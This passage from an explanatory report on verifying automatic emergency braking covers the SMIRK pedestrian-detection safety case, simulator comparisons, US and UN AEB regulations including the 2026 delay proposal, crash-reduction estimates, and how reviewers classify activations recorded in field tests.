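| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone had too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the anomaly detector to pass. Position errors were small, at most 12.8 cm.

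The limit in the last row doesn't match the written requirement, which is that in 99% of five-image sequences the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. That allows worse performance in 1% of sequences, but the results table allows it in 3%. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK's rate is 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the written one. One of the two numbers may be a slip. Borg and colleagues don't comment on the difference, and they report that the independent verification found all requirements met.

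An assessor who took every false detection for a phantom would also misjudge the system. The team used the common IoU threshold of 0.5, so a box around a distant child could count as false because it was too large, even though braking for that child would be right. Borg and colleagues spent considerable time getting everyone on the project to understand this, and they recommend internal training for other teams.

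The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of pedestrian position, speed, angle and appearance so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. Both collisions counted as passes because the tests required only that SMIRK begin to brake. In another 13 scenarios, which used geometric shapes, it never braked.

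### What the anomaly detector costs

SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image, here to about a thirtieth of its size, and then rebuild it. It rebuilds images like those in its training set more accurately than others. SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If the result exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and doesn't brake.

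Getting this to work took several human decisions. At first the team fed in the whole camera image, but the background obscured the differences between a person and a cone. The team tried three ways of cropping the image and settled on stretching the contents of the detection box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. At close range the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people, so the team compared several cut-offs and switched it off for objects nearer than 10 m. The team also decided that an object, once rejected, stays rejected, so one wrong rejection at 40 m can rule out braking for the rest of the approach.

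In the internal tests, the component cut false detections from 711 to 20, while the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose only from 191 to 212. In the verification set, it added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and removed 307 false detections within 80 m. SMIRK therefore lost about nine correct detections for each false one it removed.

Of the additional misses, 13 involved the businesswoman, 203 the child and 2,546 the construction worker. The construction worker is the only man in the verification set, and his clothes may look too different from those of the three training figures. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group and don't discuss him. SMIRK braked for him in all four system tests that included him. But road workers work on the road, so an assessor should want an explanation for these misses before accepting the 3.2% average.

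Rejecting unfamiliar objects is safe only if not braking is safe. The SMIRK argument relies on the driver, who remains in control when the system does not brake. This works well for a cardboard box on the road, but if the system rejects an unusual-looking pedestrian, AEB gives no help at a moment when the driver may not have seen the person.

### Who checked the work

The most thorough reviews were two Fagan inspections, a formal method of document review from the 1970s. One covered the system requirements and the other the data specification. Reviewers from the participating organizations each received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise, then read the document alone. Two weeks later they met, went through the whole text and compared findings. The authors then made corrections, and the reviewers who had raised each issue confirmed that it was resolved. The requirements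 inspection led to two new requirements, that the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and that it must work for pedestrians of any appearance.

When reviewers read alone first, the overlap between their findings also helps estimate how many problems they all missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. A simple estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that all problems are equally easy to find, and it will be too low if some are hard for everybody. The SMIRK team used this kind of estimate to judge how much work was left.

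Several smaller checks followed, in which people reviewed the scripts that generated the data and looked through a sample of the images. Engineers from the company Infotiv led the verification. They had no part in developing the model, which another company, Semcon, had built with support from the research institute RISE.

The final decision was less independent. Three of the paper's authors, who all worked for Semcon or RISE, met online and concluded that SMIRK had passed the tests of its two main safety requirements. That may be fine for a research demonstrator, but it's a weakness if a carmaker wants to copy the example.

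Outsiders also cannot fully reconstruct who did what. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the record of individual contributions. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. The partners' reluctance also suggests that a company might hesitate to publish a real safety case even if it had nothing to hide.

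### What a simulated road leaves out

The paper claims that SMIRK is safe within the stated domain, but it also states that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The synthetic images are the main reason for caution. On a real road, a camera records many things that aren't pedestrians, such as signs, shadows, bins and animals. In the simulator, nothing appears unless someone puts it there, and only the clouds move by themselves. The detector had so few negative examples that it couldn't tell people from basic shapes until the team added cylinders. The system's rejection of a cube on an empty simulated road is therefore poor evidence that it would ignore a postbox on a real one.

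The simulated radar was also crude. All pedestrians returned the same radar signal, and all shapes returned a second, simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signals might have changed the system test results.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) had already compared Pro-SiVIC with another commercial simulator, PreScan, by testing PeVi in both. They built nearly the same scene in each, a straight road with one pedestrian crossing. A search algorithm then varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations, and produced 400 in each simulator. The researchers counted a safety violation if PeVi failed to detect a pedestrian who came within 1 m or half a second of the car.

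The totals were similar, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, but when the researchers ran PreScan's violations in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 recurred. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the remaining 45 they did, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. When the researchers ran Pro-SiVIC's violations in PreScan, 212 of the 236 recurred.

Some disagreement is expected, since the algorithm searched for scenarios that were dangerous in one simulator, and a slight change in timing can turn a collision into a miss. But that can't explain another 38 scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan and overlooked the same danger in Pro-SiVIC. The simulated sensors differed, and so did the pedestrians, a man in PreScan and a woman with a different running style in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers had no real-world tests to show which simulator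 was more realistic.

They recommend using more than one simulator, and later work on lane keeping supports this. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two simulators, giving most weight to failures that occurred in both, and predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, the predictions were judged against a digital twin, which is itself a virtual model of a car.

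For a safety case, a failure in one simulator is worth investigating even if another simulator doesn't reproduce it. SMIRK has passed in only one simulator, which is weak support for a claim about real roads.

### Testing real cars without seeing inside them

In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu worked under almost the opposite conditions, with real cars but no access to their networks or training data. Hsu separates verification, which checks the training data, from validation, which tests the finished car.

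Verification begins with what the safety function must do, from which the engineer lists the objects it must detect across its operational design domain and in situations that lead to crashes, such as turning. The engineer then checks whether the dataset has enough good images of each object. Hsu tried this on eight public pedestrian datasets, relying on their published descriptions. Three datasets included rain, and none of the descriptions mentioned snow or fog. Three had night images, but none recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam.

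Those gaps helped determine the conditions for validation. Testers drove 11 cars from model year 2020 towards a moving or stationary mannequin at 40 km/h, by day and at night, and recorded whether the forward collision warning came on. For two of the cars combined, the warning came on in 36 of 37 daytime runs but in none of the 22 night runs on low beam.

Hsu's statistical test didn't flag either car on low beam, because it compared crossing pedestrians with those who were standing or walking away, and a car that misses everyone shows no difference between the two groups. A reader who looked only at which cars were flagged would overlook the worst results in the study. Hsu also concludes that the cars took longer to detect pedestrians who weren't crossing, but the data seem to show the opposite, because the paper gives these times as time to collision, where a larger number means an earlier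 warning.

The bigger difference from SMIRK is that Hsu's study can't link test failures to the datasets it examines. The datasets are public, and nothing shows that the manufacturers trained their detectors on them. A failure at night might come from missing night images, a poor camera or a cautious warning rule, and testers outside the company can't tell which. The SMIRK team could trace a failure back to the images but didn't test on real roads. A carmaker has its own training images and can test real cars, so it could trace failures on the test track back to the data.

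### When a language model drafts the documents

AMLAS requires a lot of paperwork even for a system as small as SMIRK, and language models can write documents and code quickly. Petrovic, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI for Automotive Software Development*, tried using language models for AEB at the Technical University of Munich. The models extract test scenarios from the United Nations regulation on AEB and turn them into code for a driving simulator. They also write the C++ code that controls steering, braking and acceleration on a vehicle test bench.

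The team found that language models often omit critical numbers, confuse test conditions such as laden and unladen vehicles, and have trouble with long documents. It therefore split the regulation by numbered paragraph, followed the cross-references and gave the model only the relevant passages. In another step, a model turns the requirements into a diagram of the system's structure, and a human reviewer sends corrections until satisfied.

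Petrovic and colleagues report that this could cut work on AEB from hours or days to about a minute. They don't report how many errors the reviewers corrected or missed, so it isn't clear how much of the saved time is spent on checking.

A reviewer can compare a drafted test with the regulation, but a drafted hazard analysis would be harder to review because no document lists every hazard. A hazard that the model leaves out is as easy to overlook as a pedestrian without a bounding box. ISO/PAS 8800 offers little help because it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

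The usual safeguard is to have an engineer approve whatever the model produces. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) argues that a record of this approval shows who took responsibility but doesn't establish that the work is correct. Tan cites research in which both experts and beginners relied too much on automation, and training alone didn't prevent it. In another study, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

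Tan proposes deciding separately for each piece of work whether a program can check the result against a fixed rule, a qualified person has to judge it, or the work is better done without AI. Engineers should also decide beforehand what happens when the evidence is insufficient. Tan applied this to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was no evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so the procedure sent the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. This is a single case, run by Tan, and it doesn't show that the approach reduces errors overall.

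Statistics can sometimes replace individual checks, but only with many trials. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim that fewer than one drafted test in a hundred contains an error, a team would need about 300 correct drafts in a row, and it would have to restart the count after changing the model.

For AEB, automatic checks look more practical. A program can compare every speed and vehicle load in a drafted test with the values in the regulation, so the reviewer can consider whether the tests are adequate. The same kind of program could have compared SMIRK's 2.3% with the 1% in its written requirement.

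## Track tests, legal requirements and braking that comes late or not at all

Outsiders can rarely read a carmaker's safety case, but anyone with a track and a soft dummy of a vehicle or pedestrian can test the finished car. The tester drives at the dummy and records whether the car hits it. The procedure doesn't depend on how the software works, so the same test applies to a neural network and to an older radar-based system.

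The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), built its AEB standard, FMVSS 127, around such tests. It adopted the standard in 2024, and carmakers have been trying to change it since. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving them two more years to comply.

### A test with a crossing pedestrian

The target is a mannequin that a moving platform carries across the track. It has to resemble a person on both radar and camera, so NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, covers its visual and radar properties as well as its size, posture and moving limbs.

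The tester sets the speeds of the car and the mannequin, the lighting and the overlap. Overlap is the point on the car's front that would hit the mannequin if the car didn't brake, measured from one side as a percentage of the car's width, so 50% is the middle of the bumper. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and darkness at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. In darkness, the headlights therefore provide nearly all the light.

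A driver or a robot drives the car in a straight line at a steady speed. When the collision warning sounds, the driver releases the accelerator but does not brake. Instruments record when braking begins and how fast the car is going, but in the US test the result depends only on whether the car touches the mannequin.

To avoid a collision, a car may have to start braking before the mannequin enters its path. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide approaches at 60 km/h while the mannequin walks in from the right at 5 km/h, with an overlap of 50%. The mannequin enters the car's path only 0.65 s before the impact, when the car is 10.8 m away. Stopping takes 15.4 m under full braking at 9 m/s², so the car must start braking while the mannequin is still about 40 cm outside its path. With an overlap of 25%, that distance outside the path rises to about 85 cm.

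The camera-only simulator module described earlier would brake too late in both cases because of its narrow corridor and half-second delay. A wider corridor would help, but it could also cause unnecessary braking on a real street, where many people 85 cm from a car's path are about to stop at the kerb.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

The standard applies to cars, vans and pickups with a gross weight rating of up to 4,536 kg. It has four main parts.

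| Part | Test | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Approach a stationary, slower or braking vehicle target, at up to 80 km/h with no braking by the driver and up to 100 km/h with some | No contact |
| Pedestrian | Approach a mannequin that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, by day and in some tests in darkness | No contact |
| False activation | Drive over a steel plate, and between two parked cars | Automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) |
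| Malfunction | No set procedure in the 2024 rule | A warning light when the system detects a fault or a blocked sensor |

AEB must also work outside the tested speeds. In its reply to carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) gives the range as 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. Between 100 and 145 km/h, a car has to brake for the vehicle ahead, but no test measures whether it brakes soon enough.

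The rule also doesn't specify when braking should begin. Carmakers asked for a definition of an "imminent" collision, but NHTSA declined and instead removed the word from the lead-vehicle test, to make clear that the test does not evaluate timing. A car that brakes late therefore fails only if it touches the target, and a car that brakes much earlier than a driver would like can pass.

The braking-vehicle test may be the most demanding. Both vehicles travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes at up to 0.5 g. If the car behind can decelerate at 9 m/s² immediately, it must start braking within about 1.5 s of the vehicle in front to avoid a collision. At that point the time to collision (TTC) is 0.9 s. If it starts braking only when the TTC has fallen to 0.6 s, it hits the vehicle in front with a closing speed of about 19 km/h.

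### Why a single touch is a failure

Carmakers asked NHTSA to relax the pass criterion by allowing contact at up to 10 km/h and by letting a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA rejected both requests.

The first, an allowance for low-speed impacts, would have helped carmakers less than it appears to. A car that hits the target at 10 km/h under full braking needed only another 43 cm to stop. If it started at 40 km/h, braking 0.04 s earlier would have prevented the impact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, pointed to NHTSA research on three cars in which the TTC at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 s. At 40 km/h, a car that would otherwise have just stopped in time can hit the target at 20 km/h if it brakes 0.15 s later, far above the proposed allowance.

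Repeat runs would make much more difference. The table shows a car's chance of passing a single test condition under three rules, assuming the runs are independent. The rule in the middle column is close to the one in the UN regulation on AEB.

| Share of runs in which the car avoids the target | One run | Two out of three | Five out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
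| 95% | 95% | 99% | 99.6% |

A car that hits the target in one run out of five would usually pass under any of these rules. The US rule is strict mainly because it has many conditions. NHTSA can choose any speed within the stated ranges, and the car has to pass every time. If a car avoids the target in 95% of runs, its chance of getting through 20 conditions without contact is 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, it could hit the target in no more than about one run in 390.

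Carmakers consider this unreasonable for a system that depends on perception as well as brakes. NHTSA replied that carmakers decide how much their cars vary, and that every car they sell must meet the minimum, as with any other safety standard. NHTSA has legal authority to set standards that require better technology than most cars have. But the law also requires standards to be practicable, and carmakers and NHTSA disagree about whether this one is.

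Both sides have a point about reliability. On the road, the system has to work the first time to protect a pedestrian. But a manufacturer that needs a large safety margin will probably get some of it by making the car brake earlier, which can cause more false activations.

### Testing for false braking or keeping records of it

The steel plate resembles those that cover trenches in the road. It returns a strong radar echo, but the car can safely drive over it. The test with two parked cars checks whether the system brakes for objects beside the car's path, as it did in many of the false activations in the simulator module. Neither test includes a shadow, a reflection or a picture of a person on the back of a van, any of which might mislead a neural detector.

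NHTSA considered two alternatives to the tests, either having carmakers keep documents showing that they had followed process standards or having cars store data about their activations, but it kept the tests.

There is a good legal argument for that decision. US safety standards must be "stated in objective terms". Two laboratories measuring deceleration over a steel plate can expect the same result, but they might well disagree about whether a carmaker had thought hard enough about false braking. A test also gives every manufacturer the same minimum to meet.

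But a short test reveals almost nothing about a rare event. If a car brakes falsely once every 50,000 km, a run of a few hundred metres will almost certainly miss the fault unless it happens to include the trigger. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that false braking happens less than once per 100,000 km would take about 300,000 km of driving without any false braking.

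Documents can cover far more situations than two tests can, including those specific to one maker's software. An inspector could ask which harmless objects the developers had included and what they did about the failures. But a company can follow a careful process and still produce a poor system. Reviewing the documents also takes skill and patience, as the mismatched limits in the SMIRK safety case showed.

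Stored data come closest to measuring the problem, because they show how often cars brake in ordinary traffic. Collecting them requires memory and data transfer, and raises concerns about drivers' privacy. They also become available only after customers have the cars, and someone still has to decide which activations were unnecessary.

A regulator could keep the two tests as a minimum and also require records of hard braking. Doing both seems better for a neural network, because nobody can list in advance all the images that might cause errors. Investigations of false braking on public roads have relied heavily on drivers' complaints, which are much less complete than braking records would be.

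### Rules outside the United States

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and Japan apply, is much less strict. It covers speeds up to 60 km/h. A car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to about 40 km/h, but above that it only has to reduce the impact speed. The pedestrian test uses a child-sized mannequin that crosses the road in daylight, so a system that fails in darkness can still be approved.

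The regulation also allows some failed runs. Testers run each scenario twice and may add a third run if one fails, but the regulation limits the share of failed runs across all the tests. The authority assesses false braking partly through documents, in which the manufacturer has to show how the design avoids braking when a driver would see no danger.

The EU has required AEB on new models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. For AEB that responds to pedestrians and cyclists, the dates are July 2024 and July 2026. An EU approval authority has to accept the evidence that a model complies before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA later buys some of them to check that they comply.

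China began with a voluntary standard for passenger cars, GB/T 39901-2021, and has since moved towards a mandatory one that also covers light commercial vehicles.

A car that meets FMVSS 127 would have to do several things that the UN rule doesn't test, most importantly stop for pedestrians in the dark and avoid hitting a vehicle at 80 km/h or more. The US rule isn't stricter in every respect, though, because its tests don't include cyclists.

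### The proposal of November 2026

The US rule has been in dispute for longer than it took to draft. NHTSA proposed it in June 2023 and issued the final version, which most manufacturers must meet by September 2029, in May 2024. In November 2024 the agency corrected some details, including an error that made the test with a partly hidden pedestrian too hard for very narrow cars, but rejected most of the carmakers' other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on NHTSA’s Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024) called the decision "Wrong on the merits. Wrong on the science."

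The Alliance sued in January 2025. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology" and objected in particular to the requirement that cars avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 100 km/h (Carrier Management, 2025). Three days after the Alliance sued, the new Trump administration froze pending regulations. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The freeze did not change the 2029 deadline.

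On 24 November 2026 NHTSA announced a proposal to move the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers, and companies that complete or alter vehicles, would have until 1 September 2032 instead of 2030. NHTSA writes in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the dates "would shift", although the headline makes the change sound final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts a new rule.

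The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may deviate from their targets. It would add a procedure for checking that a system detects its own malfunctions, a request from carmakers that NHTSA refused in 2024. The agency is asking for data on whether the rule is practicable, how often cars brake unnecessarily and what risks unexpected braking creates. The responses could lead to larger changes than a new date.

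NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the requirements. The group, an alliance of consumer, health and safety organizations and insurers, points out that the original schedule gave carmakers more than five years to comply. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce self-driving cars sooner, since they need automatic braking too.

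Its argument that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB is weaker, because having some form of AEB is poor evidence that a car could meet FMVSS 127. Many carmakers installed AEB under a voluntary 2016 agreement with a very low standard, which *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes. It was published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 25 mph, so a car that hit the target at 15 mph could pass.

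Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* makes a better case for a mandate. The organization, which tests consumer products, says AEB performance varies between models. Buyers cannot judge this in a showroom, so a minimum standard would help them even if the best systems kept improving without one.

### Where cars brake late or not at all

NHTSA and the carmakers rely on largely the same test results but disagree about whether the rule is practicable. In NHTSA's 2020 research, no vehicle met all the requirements that later went into the rule. When NHTSA tested 2023 models against a vehicle ahead, one avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, though not in every run of the hardest test. The Alliance argued that one car's partial success doesn't make the rule practicable for everyone. NHTSA replied that the manufacturer had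 not designed the car to meet the rule, and that the car cost less than the average new one.

IIHS results show faster progress at somewhat lower speeds. In its 70 km/h test with a stationary car, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% among 2023 models to 56% among 2024 models. This is a large improvement for one year, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of vehicle. The other 44% of the 2024 models hit the target at least once.

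Preliminary NHTSA tests of 2025 models found that cars still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's announcement includes no failure rates or impact speeds, so readers can't tell whether most cars narrowly miss the standard or fall far short of it. The finding is weak support for a delay of exactly two years, but it is compatible with the IIHS results, because IIHS tested at 70 km/h and the US rule goes up to 100 km/h.

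Targets other than cars and pedestrians cause further problems. In 2024, IIHS replaced its original test with one that also uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer, at speeds from 50 to 70 km/h. The car has to brake for the motorcycle, but for the trailer it only has to warn the driver in time. Only one of the first ten small SUVs that IIHS rated this way earned the top rating. IIHS says manufacturers have since responded to the challenge.

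In a 2025 IIHS study, researchers drove three small 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes, which included a reflective jacket and reflective strips like those on road workers' uniforms. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective clothing made detection worse in some runs, although it helps human drivers see pedestrians.

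That result resembles SMIRK's, where a simulated construction worker accounted for most of the additional misses when the anomaly detector was on. The Honda and Mazda detectors may also have been trained on too few images of people in reflective clothing. Alternatively, bright strips might have overexposed parts of the image, or the camera might have detected the mannequin and a later rule rejected the detection. The track test measured impacts, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

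At high speeds too, a failure may have nothing to do with the neural network. To stop before a stationary object, a car has to start full braking at a time to collision (TTC) of at least its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At 9 m/s² this is 0.8 s from 50 km/h, 1.2 s from 80 km/h and 1.5 s from 100 km/h. Because braking earlier raises the risk of false braking, a manufacturer might deliberately make its system wait. The car would then hit the target even with perfect perception.

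Engineers at the carmaker can look for the cause of a failed run in its log. If the log contains no box around the mannequin, the detector missed it. If there is a box but the system kept losing track of it, the problem lies in tracking. If the system tracked the mannequin properly and still didn't brake, the engineers should look at the decision rules. An outside tester needs the same log to find the cause, but none of the rules' pass criteria require access to it.

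### How many crashes AEB prevents

A car that fails a demanding track test can still prevent many crashes. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA cites IIHS estimates of a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes for cars with AEB and a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes for cars whose AEB also detects pedestrians.

A larger 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, reached a similar result for front-to-rear crashes. It estimated a reduction of 49% overall, and the figure rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. For crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, it found a reduction of only 9%. The two pedestrian estimates cover different crashes and use different methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that the systems have become worse.

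Cars with AEB may cover more or fewer kilometres than other cars, so researchers have to account for how much people drive. One common method compares how often a car hits the vehicle ahead with how often it is hit from behind. If cars without AEB hit 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are hit, and similar cars with AEB hit 50 for every 100 times they are hit, the estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 50%.

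This method assumes that AEB doesn't affect how often a car is struck from behind. If false or unusually hard braking causes some of those crashes, the comparison group grows and AEB looks more effective than it is. In the example, if AEB cars strike 50 vehicles but are struck 110 times instead of 100, the method gives a reduction of 55% instead of 50%. The effect is probably small, since false braking is rare, but it could not be detected by counting front-end crashes alone.

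The estimates also cover whole systems, including the warning that comes before braking. Many of the cars used radar, either without cameras or combined with older image processing. The rise from 46% to 52% is consistent with better technology, but it can't show how much neural networks contributed.

A 50% reduction in crashes doesn't mean a 50% reduction in deaths, because low-speed bumps in traffic are common and relatively easy for AEB to prevent, while most serious injuries happen at speeds above those in the 2016 agreement. IIHS researchers have also found that AEB reduced crashes less when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle (41%) or a medium or heavy truck (38%) than when it was another car (53%). These reductions are still substantial, so AEB is useful even with unusual targets that it handles less well.

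The numbers for pedestrians are more worrying. In 2019, 1,798 people died in US rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, while 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes. Most pedestrian deaths (77%) happen in the dark, but the IIHS study behind the 27% estimate found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on unlit roads at night. NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save at least 362 lives a year, and the tests in darkness are an important part of it. Doubling that number wouldn't give the deaths caused by a two-year delay, because many cars will improve anyway, but a delay would let manufacturers keep selling cars that detect pedestrians well only in daylight.

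## How people judge activations recorded in test driving

On a test track, engineers set up the danger themselves, so they know in advance whether the car should brake. In a field operational test, carmakers and researchers drive instrumented vehicles on public roads to record how a system behaves in ordinary traffic, where nobody knows this in advance. Someone therefore has to review each activation afterwards and decide whether the car needed to brake. This is hard because false braking is very rare and engineers don't agree on what "needed" means.

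### Why rare false braking takes millions of kilometres

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its AEB brakes falsely less than once per million km. At that limit, a driver who covers 15,000 km a year would experience one false braking about every 67 years, but a million cars driven that distance would produce 15,000 a year.

If false activations happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per km, the chance of seeing none in *n* km is:

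P(none) = e^(−*rn*)

For a 95% upper bound, the engineer finds the rate at which a record with no false activations would occur only 5% of the time. That gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, hence the 3/*n* rule used earlier. To lower the bound to one false activation per million km, the cars must cover 3 million km without any. Twenty test cars each driving 400 km a day would need 375 days.

One false activation raises the distance to 4.7 million km, and five raise it to 10.5 million. A reviewer's verdict on a single doubtful event can therefore add seven months of driving, which is a good reason to choose a reviewer who isn't responsible for the schedule.

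The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Betschinske and Peters ran their simplified AEB on drone recordings of traffic at several kinds of site. It never braked in 36,000 km of motorway driving, but it braked at least 169 times in 602 km at intersections. Three million kilometres on motorways without false braking would be almost no evidence about false braking in a town, so the test routes need roughly the same mix of roads as customers' journeys.

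### Replaying old drives with new software

A team that changes its software after 2 million km can't add new kilometres to that total, because the earlier ones tested a different program. Open-loop replay lets the team reuse the earlier drives. The test cars store their camera images, radar readings, speed, steering and pedal positions. Engineers feed these recordings into the new version and log every moment when it would have braked. They can run the replay on many computers at once and compare two versions on exactly the same traffic.

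"Open loop" means that the software's decisions don't affect the data it receives next. When the new version decides to brake, the recorded car continues at its recorded speed. The replay shows when braking would have started, but not whether the car would have stopped in time or been hit from behind. A simulator can continue the scene from that point, but only by assuming how everyone would have reacted.

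The recorded driver's reactions also limit what reviewers can learn from replay. If she braked two seconds before a likely collision, the danger passed before a system with a 1.6 s threshold would have activated, so reviewers can't tell whether the system would have helped. Attentive drivers end most dangerous moments this way, so replay is much better for finding false activations than missed or delayed ones.

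If the team saved only short clips around the old version's activations, it can't use them to discover whether the new version brakes falsely somewhere else. Once engineers have adjusted the software until it stops braking at the known trouble spots, recordings from those spots are no longer fresh evidence, just as a detector's training images make a poor test set.

### Three meanings of "braking was needed"

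Betschinske and Peters found that earlier research defined necessary braking in three ways. Under the first definition, braking was necessary if the driver would have wanted it, and under the second, if the situation was objectively dangerous. Under the third and strictest, it was necessary if a crash would otherwise have happened.

For example, a car might approach a junction at 40 km/h while a cyclist crosses in front of it. The AEB predicts that the car will hit the bicycle's back wheel in 1.5 s, so it would brake. In the recording, the cyclist pedals a little harder and the car passes half a metre behind the wheel without slowing. The driver was watching the cyclist the whole time and would have found the braking annoying. The activation is false if judged by the driver's wishes, or by the outcome, since there was no crash even without braking. It is correct if judged by the degree of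 danger, since most people would call half a metre at that speed dangerous.

If the driver had been looking at a phone, she might have been grateful for the braking, even though both vehicles would have moved the same way. A reviewer using the first definition therefore needs to know what the driver was doing.

The second definition seems more objective, but it needs a threshold for danger. Betschinske and Peters quote Helmer, who wrote that there is "no generally accepted or universally applicable definition" of "dangerous".

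The third has a clear criterion, but the reviewer judges the system with hindsight. As the track-test examples showed, a car may have to brake for a pedestrian who hasn't yet entered its path. If she then stops at the kerb, the braking counts as false, even if a careful driver with the same information would have braked too. The reviewer also has to estimate what would have happened without the braking, because the recording can't show it.

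Reviewers can go wrong under any of the three if they don't know which object the system reacted to. Betschinske and Peters give the example of an AEB that brakes for a "ghost object", something that isn't there, when the traffic happens to look dangerous for another reason. A person watching the replay might well approve of the braking because of that other danger.

### What reviewers made of 6,000 truck activations

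The most detailed public example of this kind of review is *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016), though it is now dated. Virginia Tech ran the study for NHTSA, recording 150 articulated trucks on their normal delivery routes, with 169 drivers from seven haulage companies. Each truck had one of two commercial systems, Bendix Wingman Advanced or Meritor WABCO OnGuard, which the researchers anonymized as Company A and Company B.

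Braking on these trucks relied on a single radar in the front bumper, which measured the distance and speed of objects but could not detect a turn signal or the state of the road. These early systems also braked only for moving vehicles. The braking results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a neural detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. The lane departure warning used a camera mounted on the windscreen. The method is still useful, as is the evidence of the trouble the categories cause.

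The systems produced about 885,000 activations, far too many to watch. The researchers took every automatic braking event and almost every "impact alert" (an urgent collision warning), then randomly sampled the more common kinds to bring the total to 6,000. If several activations came within five seconds of each other, only the most urgent was eligible, so that one incident wasn't counted several times.

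Trained reviewers watched video of the road and of the driver's face, starting 20 s before the event. They first decided whether there had been a real conflict, meaning a crash, a near-crash or a situation in which the driver had to act to avoid a crash. If there had been no conflict, they labeled the activation "advisory" when the radar was tracking a valid object, such as a slower truck ahead, and "false" when it was tracking an invalid object or a vehicle in another lane. For lane warnings, the three categories were an unintentional departure, an intentional one, and no departure across a valid marking.

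| Activation | Company | Real conflict or unintentional departure | Advisory or intentional departure | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | A (234 events) | 31% | 68% | 0.4% |
| | B (30 events) | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Impact alert | A (1,424) | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| | B (538) | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Stationary-object alert | A (227) | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| | B (227) | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Lane departure warning | A (760) | 22% | 76% | 2% |
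| | B (752) | 34% | 65% | 1% |

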